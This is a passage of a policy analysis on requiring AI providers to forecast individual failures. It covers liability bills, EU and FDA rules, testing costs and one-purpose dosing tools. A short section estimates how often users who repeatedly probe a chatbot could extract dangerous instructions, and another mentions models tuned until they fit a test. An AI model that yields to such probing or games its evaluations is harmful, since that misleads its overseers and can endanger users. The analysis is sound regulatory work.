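Because a log can be used to prove what a provider knew, some lawyers may advise keeping as little as possible. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum of only six months. Under the EU directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, so a provider could delete the log long before the claim. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that a company has, and it is unclear whether a court would presume a defect if the company had lawfully deleted its records. In US federal courts, a company must keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to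 presume they were unfavorable. A law requiring failure predictors should therefore require providers to keep logs for at least the length of time people have to sue.

### US proposals on disclosure and developers' liability

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, is the clearest attempt to offer developers legal protection in exchange for disclosure. It would make a developer immune from civil liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and the model specification before release. The model card would be similar to the one the FDA suggests for medical devices, and the specification would include the hidden instructions that shape the product's answers. The developer would also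 have to tell professionals about "known limitations, failure modes, and appropriate domains of use".

The bill's duties amount to publishing a list of weak areas, the mildest requirement in the range described at the start. The bill sets no minimum accuracy and requires no forecast for individual cases. A developer could tell pharmacists that its chatbot is unreliable on children's doses, do nothing more, and be immune from liability if a pharmacist relied on such an answer. The immunity doesn't cover recklessness or willful misconduct, which might include switching off a predictor known to work.

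The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new way for the product to fail. If it missed the deadline and this caused later harm, it would lose its immunity for that harm. But for a new type of failure, the 30 days would start only when the developer discovered it, so a company that monitored its product carefully would take on more duties than one that didn't.

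The office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, writes in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that "licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice" they give. As of April 2026, FYI's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* listed no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction in June 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. At the state level, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would similarly shield developers that publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.

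More recent federal proposals would increase developers' liability. The SAFE AI Act would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the act on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). On 4 December it was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

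The SAFE AI Act's liability rule seems to fit an agent that breaks into another company's computers better than a chatbot that gives a pharmacist a wrong dose. Failure forecasts might also matter less under this rule. If developers have to pay for unintended actions however careful they were, a forecast would help them avoid the harm but wouldn't excuse them from liability.

The AI LEAD Act, another Senate bill, would apply ordinary product liability to AI. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists claims for defective design and failure to warn. The bill would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a separate discussion draft that would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. A failure forecast could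 become important evidence under such a duty.

### Shifting blame, or making risk foreseeable

If flagging a case passes responsibility to the user, the provider has a reason to flag too many cases. In the 10,000-case example, the provider would pay 100,000 for the 100 unflagged failures. If it flagged another 3,000 cases, including 50 of those failures, its bill would fall to 50,000, but users would have to spend 60,000 on reviews that could prevent at most 50,000 worth of harm. Coverage would drop from 85% to 55%. Setting a minimum for coverage would limit this tactic.

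Providers can also shift the cost by contract. The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) goes further for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. It would exempt deployers and users from liability and void contracts that make others cover a developer's losses.

Zhou and colleagues make the opposite argument, based on foreseeability. Without a predictor, a provider can claim that it had no idea the chatbot would fail on a particular question. If the provider's own log contains a 40% forecast for that question, it can no longer claim this and has to explain why it showed the answer at all.

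Both effects are real, and which is stronger probably depends on what the provider did with the forecast. Showing a bare percentage beside an answer leaves the decision to the user and gives the provider a defense. If the system refuses the case or sends it to somebody competent, there is much less blame to shift. Bare percentages are riskiest for professionals, since the mock jurors judged radiologists harshly for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right. The British rule on takeover demands is fairer than a bare percentage because it gives the driver a specific task and time to do it.

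Legislators could offer providers with an audited predictor a safe harbor, which is legal protection for companies that meet set conditions. Unlike the RISE Act, it could require the predictor to pass a sealed test with a maximum failure rate and minimum coverage, and require the provider to keep the predictor's logs and monitor the results. The protection would apply only to the tested version and the kinds of cases in the test, so a provider whose test covered only adults would not be protected in cases involving children.

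Full immunity would still leave the injured without compensation. In the example, patients would have to bear the 100,000 cost of the 100 unflagged failures. Spread over all 10,000 cases, that is only 10 per case, which the provider could cover with insurance and add to its price. A better safe harbor would protect an audited provider from punitive damages and from a finding of negligence, but still make it compensate the people its product injures. The duty to compensate would also keep some pressure on the provider to improve after passing the test.

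EU member states could not offer full immunity, because the directive bars them from giving injured people less protection than it does. They could take a successful audit into account when setting fines. In a lawsuit, the audit would be evidence that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and the family could use the logs to dispute this.

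## Whether providers of general-purpose models could comply

The provider of a general-purpose model would find the full requirement much harder to meet than the maker of an X-ray program would. The provider would need a written standard of failure, test cases like the ones its users bring, and a predictor that keeps working while the model and its uses change. Nobody can write one standard for a product that answers questions about drug doses, tax forms and wedding speeches. Some of the obstacles are mostly financial, but the provider can remove others only by limiting what the product is for.

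### Open-ended questions and hostile users

The FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper on generative AI that a device's possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous for the usual tests on a representative sample, as Eglovitch reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). But the number of possibilities isn't the main difficulty, because a random sample of 10,000 questions gives as good an estimate for a billion questions as for a million.

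General-purpose models are hard to test because people ask them many kinds of questions, and the mix changes. Suppose one in 1,000 questions to a general chatbot concerns a drug dose. A random sample of 10,000 questions would contain about ten of them, and if the chatbot got all ten right, the examiner could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate on doses was below about 26%. A developer that runs its own chatbot can fix this by sampling more heavily from the uses where failures do the most harm. But it can't sample uses that people haven't invented yet, so its test results would have to expire.

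Many requests have no agreed standard of correctness either. Suppose one grader rejects 3% of the chatbot's draft letters and another rejects 8% of the same letters. Whether the chatbot met a 1.5% ceiling on the residual failure rate would then depend mostly on who did the grading. A rule could count only failures that people can check, such as an invented fact or a wrong date. Graders would agree more often, but a pass would no longer show that the letters were good.

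Users who try to cause failures are a harder problem, because the statistical guarantees assume that nobody chooses cases for their chance of breaking the system. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to 0.1% of the prompts designed to extract them, somebody who tries 1,000 such prompts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even without learning from the failed attempts. Real attackers do learn, and if the system refuses flagged prompts, each refusal helps them find prompts that the predictor misses.

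A regulator could leave deliberate attacks out of the statistical test and pay specialists to attack the system and its predictor together for a fixed time. The specialists would find weaknesses, but their results wouldn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate. Deliberate attacks are less of a concern for the pharmacist's dose chatbot, since few pharmacists would want it to give a wrong dose.

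For long agent tasks, the available evidence supports forecasting failure before the agent starts, but gives very little support for forecasting it in the early turns. A provider could therefore refuse tasks that look too hard, and require a person's approval before the agent does anything irreversible. Proving that the failure rate is below 0.1% would still require at least 3,000 tasks without a failure. If a reviewer needs two hours to check each one, that would take 6,000 hours. Automated checks take less of reviewers' time where they exist, as they do for some software, but they detect only the failures that somebody thought to test for.

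### Graded answers and four models in seven weeks

Grading 10,000 answers from the dose chatbot would take about 1,670 hours, or about a year's work for one person. A general chatbot with 50 high-stakes uses would need 50 such tests, or about 50 years' work. A leading developer could afford that, but a start-up probably couldn't.

Automation can considerably reduce the work of complying. The demand ratings in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* don't depend on the model being tested, so a developer can reuse the rated questions for each new release. A much smaller selection of the questions also gave consistent ability profiles. But these benchmark questions have known answers, unlike the questions users ask.

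For real cases, Innolitics suggests having people grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and using those grades to set up a language model to grade the rest. For the dose chatbot, this would reduce the human work to about 170 hours. The examiner would still have to check the model's grades against human grades from time to time, particularly on the rare failures that matter most.

Frequent model releases multiply whatever work remains. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026), reports that Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. Moving the dose chatbot to each new model and repeating its full test by hand would have required about 24 full-time graders for those seven weeks. A six-week audit would have certified the first model about a week before the fourth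 came out.

The developer could keep an audited version available for high-stakes uses and offer the newest one for everything else. Users would then sometimes get an older model that makes more mistakes overall but has a tested predictor. If the old model fails on 5% of dose questions but on only 1.2% of those it still answers after flagging, it is safer for the questions it answers than a new model that fails on 2%. If the new model failed on only 0.5%, the delay would do harm, and a regulator would need a faster test for updates that look like clear improvements.

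### The developer, the product builder and the deployer

Suppose an AI company develops the language model, a software firm builds the dose chatbot on it, and a pharmacy chain deploys the chatbot. None of the three has everything that a failure predictor needs.

| | What it has | What it lacks | What it could be responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's internals, and test results on many subjects | The product's instructions, users and outcomes | Stable versions, notice of changes, known weaknesses, access for building predictors |
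| Product builder | The definition of the use, and control of the finished product | Often the model's internals, and a say over updates | The failure standard, the predictor, the sealed test and the threshold |
| Deployer | The real mix of cases, and the outcomes | Control over the software | Acting on flags, reporting outcomes, keeping to the tested use |

The FDA's idea of testing the finished device, not the language model alone, puts the main burden on the product builder. This makes sense for failure forecasts, because the same model can fail at very different rates once a builder adds a drug database or changes its standing instructions. A predictor trained on the model alone would have learned to forecast the model's failures rather than the product's.

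Groups representing health-care providers told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), they argue that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. That is mostly right for tests before release. After release, only the hospital or pharmacy may find out that an answer was wrong, so excusing deployers from every duty would leave the predictor's makers without data on outcomes.

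The FDA has not decided how to divide responsibility for monitoring after release. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency asked about roles for manufacturers, clinicians, institutions and professional societies. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience they don't always do so.

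A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also the product builder, so it would have both sets of duties.

### A confidential file on the model

A product builder may know little about the model it depends on. To address this, the FDA has proposed a foundation model device master file, through which the developer of a general-purpose, or foundation, model would voluntarily give the agency confidential information about it. With the developer's permission, builders could refer to the file in their own applications to the FDA. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to how a gel capsule maker can tell the FDA what is in the capsule without telling the drug companies that use it.

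According to Hall Render, a file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known limitations and failure modes, health-care test results, results for subgroups, and commitments about updates. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

Such a master file would help a regulator more than the builder of a failure predictor. The builder needs graded results for individual cases, or access to the model's token probabilities or activations, but the file is designed to let the developer withhold its contents from the builder. An FDA reviewer might learn from it that the model often gets children's doses wrong, while the company trying to predict those errors would have to discover this from its own tests. A developer could solve the problem by releasing case-level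 results to builders under a confidentiality agreement.

The commitments about updates may be the most useful part, since a predictor can go out of date without its owner noticing. Covington notes that the FDA asked which contracts and technical controls would let device makers detect and respond to changes in someone else's model. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate advance notice and "version pinning", which keeps a product on a fixed version of the model. The FDA is considering responses to changes that range from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorization before the change takes effect.

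Developers may not volunteer much information. According to Innolitics, the discussion paper mentions their "limited incentive to disclose", although the consultancy thinks that disclosure could help a developer win customers. Small builders are also poorly placed to demand it. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) warns that a builder that complains about a developer risks worse access, higher prices or losing the service. A law that makes the builder responsible for the predictor should therefore require the developer to give notice of changes and keep old versions available for a minimum period.

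### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own computers. The developer doesn't see the questions or answers, so it can't sample real use or monitor the residual failure rate. Nor can it withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. It could publish an assessor with the model, but users could leave the assessor out, and further training of the model could make the assessor's forecasts wrong.

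For a product builder, though, an open-weight model removes two of the obstacles. The builder has full access to the activations, so it can train a probe. The downloaded version never changes unless the builder changes it, so the developer's release schedule doesn't matter. An auditor can use a cryptographic hash to confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested.

A workable rule would place the duty to forecast failures on whoever turns the model into a product for a declared use. It could reasonably require the original developer to publish its graded test results case by case, which would take little effort and would let others train assessors. Nobody could enforce the requirement against a person who runs the model at home to answer their own questions. That person takes a risk similar to looking up a dose in an unreliable book, but an agent running at home could harm other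 people, and a rule about products would not cover it.

### What frontier developers already have to do

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give product builders enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, which broadly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers of models that pose systemic risk also have to evaluate and reduce it. These duties have applied since August 2025 (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, *Science*, 2026).

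A draft EU regulation of March 2026 sets out how the European Commission could examine general-purpose models. Uuk reports that the draft would give the Commission access to the parameters, the hosting infrastructure and anything else the developer's employees can use. The Commission could also make a developer switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. A similar power would help auditors keep their questions secret when they test a failure predictor.

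In the United States, the main duties come from state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

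None of these laws requires a forecast for an individual case, so a developer could comply with all three states' laws without knowing which of the pharmacist's questions its model will get wrong. A safety framework describes how a company decides whether a whole model is too dangerous to release, and an incident report is filed after the harm has happened. The incidents are also far larger than a wrong dose. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

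A failure predictor would be just as poor a substitute for these laws. Regulators can't check forecasts of catastrophe against 3,000 graded cases, so for the largest risks they have to rely on tests of dangerous abilities, on security, and on judgment about a company's procedures.

### How much testing the law can justify

Under EU law, a measure must be proportionate, which Mougán and colleagues divide into three conditions. It must be suitable, meaning reasonably effective for a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well; and balanced, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. They apply these conditions to evaluations of general-purpose models, but the conditions also fit failure predictors.

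A predictor of failures on questions about drug doses could plausibly work, because the questions resemble one another and have correct answers. The evidence that one predictor could cover everything a chatbot does is much weaker, because forecasts get much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Even a good predictor might not be necessary. If the dose chatbot can look up every dose in a reliable database and refuse to answer when the drug isn't listed, that may prevent as many failures as a predictor would, at lower cost. A regulator would have to compare the two before making a predictor compulsory.

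Whether the requirement saves more than it costs depends on how many people use the product and how often it changes. With the invented costs used earlier, a predictor saves 170,000 per 10,000 cases even when reviewers catch only half of the flagged failures. If an hour of grading costs 60, one full test costs about 100,000. A tool that handles 10,000 cases a year and changes once a year would therefore save about 70,000 after testing. If it changes twice a year, the tests cost more than the predictor saves. A tool that handles a million cases a year would save 17 million, enough to pay for a test every week.

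Mougán and colleagues note that regulators have no established method for deciding when an evaluation is proportionate, which makes them more likely to rely on value judgments and to write rules that are too weak or too burdensome. A rule for failure predictors could reduce that risk by scaling the test to the number of cases and how serious a failure would be, instead of requiring the same test of every provider.

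### The case that testing can't give assurance

A more basic objection is that no test of a deep learning system can show how it will behave on new cases. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that safety tests for other products work because a causal theory connects the test to later use. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, physics implies that it will also protect them at 30 km/h, because the forces are smaller. Drug trials rely on biology in a similar way, for instance when researchers choose patients of different weights.

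Nobody has such a theory for a large neural network, which can use any pattern in its training data that helps it get the right answer. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy on six requests, some dangerous and some innocent. If all the dangerous ones happen to contain the word "help", the toy can pass by refusing any request with that word, and still explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks without using it. They conclude that passing a benchmark of any size can't show how a model will behave. They add that developers who keep changing a model until it passes will end up with one that fits the test, even when the test is hidden.

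The objection also applies to failure predictors, since most are models that learn patterns from data. The PredictaBoard predictor that seemed to treat long questions as hard may have learned this kind of shortcut.

But a prediction doesn't have to rest on a causal theory. If an examiner draws test cases at random from real use, the upper bound on the failure rate holds whatever is happening inside the model, just as a pollster can estimate an election result without a theory of how people choose. Doctors also used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it reduces pain. The toy passes its test because the test consists of six requests that somebody wrote by hand. With several thousand requests from real children, a shortcut that often failed would probably show up. Using each sealed test only once, and counting earlier attempts, addresses much of the worry about repeated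 changes.

The objection from Stanovsky and colleagues is much harder to answer where random sampling isn't possible. A random sample of last month's questions gives no guarantee about next month's new uses, about attackers, or about a disaster too rare to appear in the sample. General chatbots face all three problems. A dosing tool with a fixed purpose and professional users faces them less, so the objection is strong against a universal requirement and much weaker against one for narrow products.

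One proposal would create two tiers of regulation. In high-risk uses, such as medical devices, a person would actively oversee every output, however well the model did in tests. In uses where society accepts the risk, such as games, providers would attach warning labels, like those on cigarettes, that describe how the model can fail.

A failure predictor could then never exempt a high-risk case from review. In the 10,000-case example, people would also have to review the 8,500 unflagged cases, at a cost of 170,000, to catch at most 100 more failures. This is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than 1,700 when reviewers catch all 100, or more than 3,400 when they catch half. A tenfold overdose for a child may well cost more than that, but many errors in high-risk products would not. Stanovsky and colleagues also recognize that people who oversee every output can start approving them without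 real scrutiny, which is a reason to direct their attention to the cases most likely to be wrong.

### A duty for declared uses only

A narrower law would require forecasts only for high-stakes uses that the provider declares in advance. For each declared use, the provider would define failure, test a predictor and monitor the results. The product would have to refuse all other high-stakes requests.

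Part of the industry wants the FDA to take a similar approach to testing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to testing devices for general "competency" in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It prefers tests of particular tasks that identify where a system is reliable, where it isn't and what uncertainties remain. The Chamber doesn't propose failure forecasts, but a builder with those test results would already have much of the data for an assessor.

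UpDoc's insulin software shows how narrow a declared use can be. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the software is for adults with type 2 diabetes and excludes patients with type 1. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the blood glucose targets, and the software uses these settings to calculate the patient's instructions. The company may later add languages or new ways of entering data. Every update must pass all the automated tests, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so that the same readings always give the same dose.

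This is a less clear precedent for language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc described its product in June 2026 as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. The FDA's summary doesn't mention language models, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized a generative AI device. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* left open, at the time of the announcement, whether the announced product was the one in the public record. Either way, according to the trade publication Digital Health Insights, the language model doesn't decide whether to change a dose.

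This design avoids most of the need to forecast wrong doses, because ordinary software calculates the dose. Errors can still occur in the conversation, for example if the model records a spoken reading of 115 as 150. A failure predictor for that one step would be fairly easy to build and test, since the patient can confirm the number.

Refusing everything outside the declared uses is hard. Suppose a general chatbot has a million conversations a day, 1% of them about drug doses, and its provider hasn't declared that use. A filter that recognizes 95% of these conversations would still let 500 through every day, though no failure predictor had been tested for that use. If the filter also mistakenly refused 1% of the other conversations, it would block 9,900 harmless ones a day. Arnold & Porter describe how a tool might begin with general information and become more directive as the exchange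 goes on. A filter that checks only the first question would miss this change.

Providers might also declare no high-stakes uses. The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries between categories encourage companies to design around the boundary instead of the risk. A company could write "not for medical use" in its terms while its chatbot keeps answering medical questions. MedTech Dive notes that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's authority. The law would have to be based on what people actually use the product for. An auditor could draw a random sample of conversations, count the undeclared high-stakes requests the chatbot answered, and treat each as a failure.

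### One model, two products

The difference is easiest to see with a general chatbot and a medication-dosing tool built on the same language model. In this example, the tool accepts only a drug, an age, a weight and a measure of kidney function, and only pharmacists use it.

| Part of the requirement | General chatbot | Dosing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard of failure | Possible for facts and calculations, not for most advice | A dose outside the range in an agreed reference, or a missed interaction |
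| Test cases that resemble real use | Only for past use, and rare topics need extra sampling | Yes, from a supervised trial |
| Tested failure predictor | For some familiar kinds of question | Probably, with a separate assessor and a dose database |
| Ceiling on failures and floor for coverage | No meaningful single figure | One pair of limits, plus limits for children and other groups |
| Action on a flagged case | Refusal or a warning | A pharmacist trained in drug information |
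| New versions | Frequent, often outside the user's control | Fixed version, retested before each change |
| Outcomes after release | Mostly unknown | Random samples graded by pharmacists |

The dosing tool could in principle meet every part of the requirement, but only testing would show whether its predictor could reach strict limits. It would also reject many questions a pharmacist might reasonably ask, such as what to do when a patient has already taken two conflicting medicines. The coverage floor wouldn't reveal this if the examiner counted only the questions that fit the form, so the trial should also record the questions pharmacists wanted to ask but couldn't.

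The general chatbot could meet the requirement only for particular uses. Its developer could start with those where a wrong answer is most dangerous and connect the chatbot to tested tools for them. When a user asks about a dose, the chatbot would collect the age and weight, pass them to the dosing tool and return the tool's answer or refusal. The developer would have to retest the tool for this purpose, because a parent may misreport a weight that a pharmacist would have checked, and there may be no pharmacist to handle the flagged cases.
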